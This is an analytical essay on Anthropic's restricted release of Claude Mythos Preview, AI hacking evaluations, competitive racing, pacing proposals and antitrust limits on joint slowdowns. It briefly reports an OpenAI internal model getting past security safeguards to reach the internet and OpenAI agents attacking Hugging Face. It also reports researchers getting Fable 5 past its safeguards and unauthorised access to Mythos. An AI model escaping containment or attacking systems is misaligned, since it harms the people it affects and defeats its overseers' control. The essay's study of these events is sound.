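Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for giving the model to defenders first. Its 11 named partners at launch were the cloud and software companies Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and Nvidia, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They were to use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software, and to share what they learned as far as they could.

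Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, and a public report within 90 days. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens the model read and $125 per million it wrote (a token is a word or part of one). *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (Carvão, 2026) called the arrangement a departure from how companies had previously released such models.

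Anthropic did not plan to offer Mythos Preview to everyone, but it wanted to release models of the same class eventually. It first needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it planned to try them on a less capable Claude Opus model. It gave no date and no test for deciding when the safeguards were good enough.

### Bomb shelters

On a podcast later that month, Sam Altman called this "fear-based marketing". He compared it to selling bomb shelters and said such warnings help keep AI in the hands of a few people.

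The meaning of the bomb-shelter comparison depends on whether Mythos could do what Anthropic said. If it couldn't, the company was selling protection against a threat that didn't exist. If it could, the company was profiting from protection against a danger it had created. That is less flattering than Anthropic's own account, but its customers would still have needed the protection.

Anthropic's published reasons answer part of the charge. In May it wrote that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to stop people misusing such a model and perhaps causing severe harm. It said that if such a model were released without those safeguards, almost anyone could exploit flawed software cheaply. Anthropic also described limiting access to a small group as temporary. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, it added about 150 organisations in more than 15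 countries, many in industries such as power, water and healthcare. It estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people, and expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to eventually need the most advanced tools.

Altman still had a point about AI being kept in a few hands. Anthropic chose who got access, and most of the partners it named in April were among the largest technology companies in the world. Maintainers of open-source software could apply, but a small hospital had to rely on its suppliers having access.

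### Whether Mythos could do it

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports how the model did on self-contained security puzzles and a simulated attack on a company network. Mythos solved 73 per cent of the expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. The simulated attack, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and the institute estimates it would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

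These results support the claim that Mythos was a real advance, but they don't show how it would perform against a well-defended company. Nobody was defending the simulated network, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and it began with access to the network. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems, but could not say for sure whether it could attack well-defended ones.

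The better evidence on finding flaws comes from people who had to fix them. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws while testing Mythos on one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Anthropic's May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports this figure and a total of more than 10,000 serious flaws found by the partners. Anthropic had an interest in choosing good examples, but it is unlikely to have invented 271 repairs to a public browser.

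Anthropic had also used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as serious. Outside security firms, and occasionally Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of these. About 91 per cent were real, but only 62 per cent were both real and serious, so Mythos often overstated how serious a flaw was. If the unchecked flaws hold up at the same rate, the scan found nearly 3,900 serious ones.

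In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier calls the programme "a fantastic PR move" and says it is "just not true" that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. He also complains that Anthropic withholds the details and asks people to trust it.

He has a stronger case about the details. Security researchers usually wait 90 days before publishing a flaw, or about 45 days after a repair if that comes sooner, so that users have time to update. That is a good reason for Anthropic to withhold the details, but it still left the public with a total of 10,000 that outsiders couldn't check. Whether Mythos was better seems to depend on the task and the date. Mozilla compared it with an older Anthropic model, which doesn't show how Mythos compared with its best rivals. Anthropic itself says that many public models can find large numbers of flaws, and that Mythos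 is better at finding the most sophisticated ones and at exploiting them.

The institute kept testing new models, and in May it reported on a newer version of Mythos Preview and on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* In December it reported on later OpenAI models, which it had tested on a harder network called Zero Energy.

| Model | Simulated network | Result |
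|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 attempts |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | No attempts |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | Every completed run |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | All 12 runs |

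The first version of Mythos failed on Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial site, but a newer version solved it a few weeks later. An assessment of a model can therefore become outdated while the model's name stays the same.

Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a way in, as the AI Security Institute explains in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the institute admitted the speed of progress had surprised it. The result still warrants caution because, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The public version of GPT-6.2 Astra has its safeguards on.

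Even so, Anthropic's April forecast that such abilities would soon spread and grow looks right. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of the security tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that trend.

### How long the head start lasted

The restriction could help only if defenders used the time before attackers had something similar. Anthropic expected another company to take 6 to 18 months to release a comparable model, but it took about three weeks. On 30 April the institute reported that GPT-5.5 had finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts (it later gave the figure as 3). GPT-5.5 also beat Mythos on a range of the puzzles. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the promised head start was disappearing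 faster than expected.

The newer version of Mythos succeeded in 6 of ten attempts and the other model in 3, but ten attempts each are too few to show which is better. If both were equally good, a gap of at least three would still appear in roughly a quarter of such comparisons. Either way, Anthropic's forecast was too favorable to its own model. In June it still expected 6 to 12 months before "many other AI companies" had models of this class. That may yet prove right, but defenders lose their exclusive advantage as soon as one careless company has such a model.

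OpenAI restricted the ability too, so it was not careless in that sense. Its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, verifies users' identities and loosens the safeguards for those it approves. In April OpenAI expanded the programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, and gave them GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version that refuses less legitimate security work, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. A month later it limited GPT-5.5-Cyber to organisations that protect critical infrastructure, as Tarre reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5-Cyber for vetted defenders* (2026). OpenAI said most approved defenders would use the ordinary GPT-5.5, which would refuse them less often but still block requests that could cause real harm.

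OpenAI was restricting its own cyber models in the same month that Altman mocked Anthropic's launch. This isn't quite hypocrisy, because OpenAI let in far more people, individuals could qualify, and the public could use the underlying model with its guardrails on. But both companies had decided that only a minority of people should have an AI that would help them look for security flaws.

A small group that gathers intelligence on unreleased models also got around Anthropic's restriction. It gained access to Mythos Preview on the day of the announcement, apparently by guessing where Anthropic had put it, The Next Web reported, citing Bloomberg. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group had not used the model for cyberattacks, but it still had access two weeks later, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic said it was investigating. No harm is known to have resulted, but spies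 or criminals who got in the same way would have had little reason to show a journalist their access.

### What defenders did with the time

Companies that could repair their own software made a lot of progress. Mozilla made 271 repairs. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs and considered 400 of them serious. Palo Alto Networks released an update with more than five times as many fixes as usual.

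Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, did much worse. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had repaired 75, or about 14 per cent. It had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities in 281 projects and knew of 97 repairs, as Coopersmith noted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026). The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, put this repair rate at roughly 6 per cent.

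Schneier finds these numbers suspicious. Anthropic gives some ordinary explanations: most of the 90-day window remained, and maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it. It also admits a more troubling one, that it was adding work to an already overloaded system. Serious flaws took two weeks on average to repair, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

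Mythos shifted the defenders' shortage from people who could find flaws to people who could check and repair them. Restricting access to the model does not by itself ease that shortage, and could even make things slightly worse for a volunteer with a day job who receives 20 good reports in a week. The $100 million in credits paid for more searching. The $4 million in donations was closer to what the volunteers needed, but was a much smaller sum. By June Anthropic had accepted much of this, and said it would gradually move its support from finding flaws to fixing them.

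The time was therefore useful but short, and it helped most where paid engineers could use it. It is harder to say how much damage it prevented, because nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had sold Mythos in April without safeguards. The flaws that partners fixed might have gone unnoticed for another ten years, or attackers might have used them within a month.

### The public version

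On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had the safeguards needed for a general release. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and said that its safeguards were now strong enough. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, noted that the company had at first deemed the model too dangerous to release. Some of the work on safeguards predated the 2 June statement, as Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on them in the month before the launch. But because Anthropic had never published a standard for them, outsiders could not tell what had changed between the two statements.

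Fable came with separate AI systems, called classifiers, that screened for dangerous requests. If a user asked about cybersecurity, or about most topics in biology and chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic said this happened in less than 5 per cent of sessions, and that some of the requests affected were harmless. Outsiders in a bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a single trick that would defeat all the safeguards, and found none. The UK institute made some progress towards one in a brief test. The Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, the same underlying model with the cyber safeguards lifted.

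Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers the public release, which came nine weeks after the warning and left out the ability the warning was about. By this point Anthropic's arrangement looked much like OpenAI's, with a guarded model for everyone and a more permissive one for vetted users.

The release lasted three days. Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. On 12 June the US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

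Anthropic's tests suggested that this was a false alarm, because every other model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the researchers' method more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after two weeks of work that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in a post was meant to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). Public access returned on 1 July.

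The usual 90-day repair window for a flaw that Anthropic reported on launch day would have ended on 6 July. Some maintainers were therefore still within their first window when the public version came back. Restricted access had ended before they finished their repairs, so they were relying on the classifiers.

In October Anthropic replaced invitations with applications. Security teams can now apply for one of three levels of access, and the Glasswing members move into a level called Specialized Access. OpenAI has relied more on the safeguards in its public models. It reported in September that, in its own tests of attempts to get round them, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests for help with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but about one request in twelve still got through to a model that can break into Zero Energy.

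### What attackers did

The wave of attacks Anthropic feared was slow to come. By September, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks, Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). In early November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was still waiting for one. But its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" within months, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026).

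Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. But the attackers were exploiting known weaknesses, often with cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers, as Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). Glasswing mainly defended against attackers who find new flaws, so it could do little for an organisation that had not installed patches already available. Restricting Mythos also could not stop anyone from downloading a weaker model that was good enough for such attacks.

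This record probably counts partly in Anthropic's favour, since the repairs came before the attacks, and partly against it, since the attackers turned out not to need anything like Mythos. The lull is also weak evidence about the next few years. After the December tests, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). It also wrote in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier models had changed the risk for all of them.

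### Whether the warning also sold the product

The publicity very likely helped Anthropic's business. The launch publicized the model's extraordinary skill at programming and gave some of the world's biggest software buyers access to it, free at first and later at a high price. The May update on the flaws also promoted Claude Security, a product that lets business customers scan their own code with a public model. When Fable came out in June, at less than half the price of Mythos Preview, Anthropic expected very high demand. None of this shows how many customers came because of the warning, and Anthropic has not published figures that would.

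Anthropic also withheld a finished model for nine weeks from ordinary customers who would have paid for it. This looks like a costly signal of sincerity, though the cost may be smaller than it seems. In June Anthropic had too little computing capacity to include Fable permanently in its subscriptions. If capacity was just as short in April, it could not have served many more customers. The $100 million in credits is valued at Anthropic's own prices, and providing the computing presumably cost the company less.

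A sales motive would matter most if it had led Anthropic to exaggerate. The outside tests and the repairs mostly support what the company said about the model's ability. But it exaggerated its lead over competitors by at least five months, and that is the claim that would help sales most. One launch can't settle the general charge that AI companies issue warnings in order to sell. Altman's version of that charge became awkward for him five months later, when OpenAI rated its own Astra "Critical" for hacking and prepared to sell it.

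## Effects on competition between developers

Anthropic kept Mythos from the public for nine weeks, but OpenAI had a comparable model after three weeks. The effect of one company's caution therefore depends a good deal on its rivals, and both gradual release and public warnings can change how they behave. A simple mathematical model helps explain why companies that fear a disaster may still race towards it.

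### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the other teams' precautions.

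A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is drawn at random, with equal likelihood, from between 0 and a number µ. Capability mostly decides the race when µ is large, but when µ is small a team can gain a lot by taking fewer safety precautions.

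Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, µ is also 1, and neither team knows how capable either of them is. If both choose a safety level of 0.8, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning and an 80 per cent chance of avoiding disaster if it wins, so each has an expected payoff of 0.4. If one team drops to 0.7, its chance of winning rises to about 59.5 per cent and its payoff to 0.417. The other team has the same incentive, so they keep undercutting each other in smaller and smaller steps until both reach 0.5. Cutting further to 0.4 would reduce a team's payoff from 0.25 to 0.238, so neither does. This is a Nash equilibrium, a point at which no team gains by changing its choice alone. The chance of disaster has risen from 20 to 50 per cent, and each team's payoff has fallen from 0.4 to 0.25.

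The general formula comes from the same balance. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by µ, and winning is worth s × e more to the team than losing. But the cut also makes the team's AI more dangerous in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss are equal when s = µ/(en).

Armstrong and his colleagues also work out what happens when teams know more:

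| What each team knows | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en) |
| Only its own | x/(en − e + 1), where x is the winner's capability | 1 − µn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) |
| Every team's | Δ/e, where Δ is the winner's lead over the next team | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) |

Safety can't exceed 1, so the formulas for the chance of disaster change once µ is large enough for the winner to reach full safety. When teams have no knowledge, the chance of disaster falls to zero once µ reaches en. When teams know only their own capability, it becomes (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) once µ reaches en − e + 1. When they know everything, the formula has an extra term, (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ), once µ reaches e.

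The formula Δ/e, the leader's capability lead divided by enmity, is the most useful one for thinking about real companies. Suppose the leader's capability is 0.9, the follower's is 0.6, and enmity is 0.5. The leader's safety is then 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. The follower could narrowly overtake the leader by cutting its own safety to 0.3, which would give it a 30 per cent chance of a success worth 1. If it lets the leader win, it gets a 60 per cent chance of a success worth 0.5. Both options are worth 0.3, so the follower has no reason to gamble. If enmity were 1, the follower would be willing to give up all its precautions, and the leader could stay ahead only by cutting its safety to 0.3.

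With µ still at 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Every team's | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

Disaster becomes more likely as hostility between teams grows and, in most cases, as the number of teams grows. Less obviously, it is least likely when teams don't know their own or each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to hurry.

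### What the model leaves out

The model predicts how much safety the teams give up, but it doesn't represent time, so it can't be used to estimate whether a release brings dangerous AI forward by a month or a year. It also assumes a single race with a single winner, whereas today's companies release one AI model after another and several of them make money at once. Capabilities in the model are fixed and independent, while real companies hire each other's staff, copy each other's methods and raise more money when the field looks promising.

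Precautions don't always slow a company down. An AI model that follows instructions reliably is both safer and easier to sell, so some safety work pays for itself. The model of competition is therefore too pessimistic about precautions that customers want, though probably not about those they never notice, such as guarding an AI model's weights against theft.

The race model's most doubtful assumption is that every team knows exactly how dangerous its own AI is. Real developers disagree about this, and the company that worries least may go ahead because it is mistaken rather than reckless. A believable warning could change that company's mind. But teams in the model still race even though they know the danger perfectly, so informing rivals isn't always enough. A warning would also have to make them trust each other more or lead to a rule that binds them all.

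*Pacing the Frontier (2026)*, a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, describes a similar trap, in which each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. Their signatures are decent evidence that people at competing companies feel the pressure the model describes.

### How a release affects rivals

A release lets rivals test the new system, estimate how far behind they are, and see which products people will pay for. In the model, the danger rises when teams go from knowing no one's capability, not even their own, to having that information. But companies already know a fair amount about themselves, so the better comparison is between knowing only one's own capability and knowing everyone's. In the examples above, the two are equally dangerous at an enmity of 1. At 0.5, knowing everyone's capability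 is safer, and reduces the chance of disaster with two teams from 56 to 42 per cent.

Frequent release may also prevent a more dangerous kind of surprise, in which a company hides its progress for two years and then reveals a huge lead. Its rivals may then drop their precautions to catch up. Secrecy can also make rivals imagine a lead that doesn't exist. In the late 1950s, many Americans feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, although the United States was ahead.

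The launch of ChatGPT is the obvious test case. Anthropic had trained a first version of Claude by the summer of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it, partly out of concern that a release would set off a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November, and Microsoft announced a further multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in late January 2023. Google, which had mostly kept its own conversational model, LaMDA, from the public, treated ChatGPT's success as an emergency and announced a competing chatbot, Bard, on 6 February. Anthropic released Claude in March, when it was closer to what the public could already use.

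Anthropic's restraint therefore delayed the public race by a few months at most, because another company was ready to launch.

The release of ChatGPT is also evidence against the idea that small steps produce small shocks. It was a modest technical step, since developers could already use closely related OpenAI models through an API, but its commercial effect was enormous. Google had already built such a model, but it learned from the release that the public badly wanted one and that another company was supplying it. A company can divide its technical progress into small, careful releases and still set off a rush among competitors if one of them becomes popular.

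The case provides much less evidence about safety. Bard's first advertisement contained a factual error about a space telescope, which suggests haste but was far from catastrophic. Showing that ChatGPT made Google less careful would require Google's plans from before and after the launch, including any tests it shortened or dropped. It is also impossible to say what would have happened if Anthropic had gone first. Claude might have started the same rush six months earlier, or, as a little-known company's chatbot, it might have attracted a few thousand enthusiasts and caused no emergency at Google.

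It is also hard to know how much of the later investment ChatGPT caused. Language models were improving anyway, and some other product would probably have revealed the demand before long. ChatGPT probably made the race start earlier, but how much earlier depends on how long other developers would have waited to release a similar product.

### Anthropic slows down

If one developer shows restraint, its rivals may carry on as before. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced three steps that provide a small test of whether they will.

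Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported that the company wanted the time to strengthen security and improve alignment, and that no particular incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research on making later models more capable.

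The release pause keeps a model from customers but doesn't stop Anthropic from using it internally. The 14-day wait limits the internal use that could speed up development of the next model, without restricting sales.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling Anthropic's six-week pause in pretraining "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But OpenAI had also delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got past security safeguards and reached the internet, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). If the two delays were of similar length, as one commenter under StanislavKrym's post believes, Anthropic's position relative to its main rival may hardly have changed.

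Investors didn't seem alarmed either. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. One day's trading is weak evidence of what the delay will eventually cost, but it counts against the idea that a company's shares always fall when it slows down.

### How six weeks becomes three days

Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimate that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. They think their model slightly underestimates the effect.

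The main reason is that Anthropic's research continues during the delay. Its staff can look for better training methods, run smaller experiments and improve existing models. They can then apply what they have learned since November to the big run when it starts in January. Another commenter under StanislavKrym's post wonders whether Anthropic will spend the time and computing power on the later stages of training for models that have just finished pretraining. If so, the delay would slow progress even less than a real gap in the work would.

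Lifland expects more from the 14-day wait, provided that it stays in force while AI takes over AI research. He estimates that it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. This generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. All these figures are medians with a wide spread.

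Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model to look further ahead, to superintelligence, and found that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays are this short because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

Suppose, for illustration, that the old model lets a company do research at 2.5 times its unaided speed, and the new one at 3 times. During a 14-day wait, the company does 35 days' worth of unaided research instead of 42, and the new model can make up the difference in a little over two days. The total delay grows because the company waits again after each new model, so each later model starts later than it would have. Häggström calculated a delay of 84 days for the 14-day waits by multiplying 14 by six generations,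 which in effect assumes that no research happens during each wait.

These results come from a forecasting model, and nobody has observed an actual slowdown of this kind. If new models turn out to be much better researchers than their predecessors, each wait will delay progress more. The estimates also measure only the time until dangerous capabilities arrive. A six-week wait spent improving security can be worthwhile even if those capabilities arrive almost on schedule. Anthropic could gain real protection this way without slowing AI by even a day, although most people wouldn't call that pacing.

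The estimates suggest that the way to slow progress is to limit research itself. Lifland's group prefers caps on the computing power companies use for AI research and development, which would be harder to work around than a delay to one training run. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to train models that score better than a set level until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

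Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think such a limit would help, but less than other proposals. Companies could still make a model more capable after pretraining, and they could manipulate the measure. For example, a model that never used the letter Z would be worse at predicting ordinary text but could still be extremely capable.

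### When an agreement to slow down is illegal

A common limit would spare each company from slowing down first, but American law makes it risky for companies to agree on one. The Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they condemn some kinds without hearing any justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that agreements between competitors to limit output normally fall into this group, and a joint pause in developing and releasing models looks a lot like such an agreement.

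A company that pauses alone runs little legal risk, because the law targets agreements. Felstead compares this with a formal pact, in which companies promise to stop when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and with an arrangement in which each company signs a separate contract with a shared auditor. The auditor makes the scheme easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product. To work, a joint pause needs firm commitments, ways to check on rivals and penalties for cheating, but a plaintiff would use these same features to prove that an agreement exists.

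A safety defence may not succeed in an antitrust case. The Supreme Court rejected such a defence from an association of engineers, which had banned competitive bidding on the ground that price competition would endanger the public. The court saw the defence as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead accepts that a court might be more sympathetic to a defence based on catastrophic risks from AI, but a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the harm.

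On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they claim that a joint slowdown would make their subscriptions worth less. They don't object to each company slowing down for its own reasons.

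The plaintiffs' evidence consists almost entirely of public statements, as Stan (2026) describes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. Amodei had written in an essay that some safety conversations between companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI didn't intend to wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief said it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other leaders' replies as acceptance.

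A court may well disagree, since agreeing in public that a slowdown would be good differs from promising one. Still, the suit makes it harder to combine a warning with a call to slow down, because the more clearly a chief executive says what rivals should do, the more the warning resembles an invitation to make a deal. Irving's suggestion that a company pause first and announce that it will resume if nobody follows might raise the same problem, although the company would be acting alone.

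Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, which the Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. A slowdown that applied only to the leading companies would give everyone behind them a chance to catch up, but a limit on capability for all companies could protect the leaders, who could stay at the limit with their customers and money while newcomers struggled to reach it.

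Lawyers also disagree about whether the companies need an antitrust exemption. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves them more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. This argument is more plausible for sharing test results than for agreeing when to stop. Felstead's cleanest solution is a law requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds, because companies that obey a legal duty aren't conspiring, but he doesn't expect such a law soon.

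### China and open weights

The most common argument against slowing down is that an American law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei gives this as one of his reasons for rejecting a pause, and he estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

That lead limits how much time a purely American slowdown could provide. If Gould and Bostock are right and Chinese developers don't slow down, a 60-day wait would use up about four months of the lead, or between a third and two-thirds of it. The 14-day wait would use up about five weeks. The lead is therefore easily long enough for Anthropic's current experiment and, with less margin, for Amodei's proposed law. It isn't long enough for the extra "year or two" that he hopes pacing will provide, unless the United States extends its lead or China slows down too.

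Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and that there are other ways to hold China back. Lifland wants many years of slowdown, and no plausible lead is long enough for that. They disagree more about how long it takes to make superintelligence safe than about China.

The race model offers some support for trying to extend the lead. When all developers know how far along the others are, the leader's safety is Δ/e, its lead divided by enmity, so a larger lead lets it be more careful. Controls on exports of AI chips could increase Δ, and so could better security, since a rival that steals a model's weights closes the gap at once. Anthropic's reason for delaying its pretraining is therefore also partly competitive. But measures that hold a rival back may also increase enmity, which cancels some of the benefit. If a policy increased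 both the lead and enmity by half, the leader would be no safer than before.

Reducing enmity between competitors can also make a race less dangerous. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei has welcomed. A hotline won't slow development, but it might show each side that the other also has accidents and wants to avoid them.

Chinese progress also depends partly on American progress. Developers can train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post has the impression that OpenAI and Anthropic have made this much harder for Chinese companies, which have started to fall behind as a result. To the extent that Chinese developers rely on distillation, an American company that holds back its best models slows them down too, so the American lead shrinks by less than the length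 of the delay.

Models with open weights also make restraint harder, because anyone with enough computing power can keep improving them while the leading companies wait. An agreement among four American companies would not cover developers elsewhere that publish their weights. A delay therefore helps prevent misuse only until an open model can do the same damage. The frontier matters more for loss of control, because the most capable systems will probably appear first inside the few companies that can afford to train them. A slowdown among those companies could reduce that danger even while less capable open models continue to improve.

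## Whether the companies' warnings are credible

A warning can make rivals more careful or prompt legislatures to act only if people believe it, and many people don't believe AI companies' warnings. Some think the companies exaggerate for gain, while others think their leaders are sincere but wrong. Evidence that the leaders are sincere would help answer the first complaint but not necessarily the second.

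### Danger as advertising

One charge is that the companies' warnings advertise their models' power, since a model capable of killing everyone would presumably also be capable of commercial work such as accounting. Altman said something similar in April 2026 when he mocked the launch of Claude Mythos, and the timing of later warnings made the charge easy to believe. Within two weeks, ending in June, OpenAI and Anthropic both published papers warning that AI was advancing faster than regulation, released their most powerful models yet, and filed confidentially to go public, according to Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (2026).

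The September warnings came a few weeks before Anthropic was due to begin marketing its shares. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), which carries an Associated Press report, suggests that the companies wanted new capital, public favour before the midterm elections, and a say in how they would be overseen. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction, the companies saw a chance to present themselves as cautious market leaders.

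The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because companies of this size launch products and raise money so often that almost any warning will fall close to one or the other. Amodei's September essay also came two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which explains its date at least as well as the share sale does. A fairer test would count each company's warnings over several years and check whether they cluster before it raises money.

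### Rules that suit large firms

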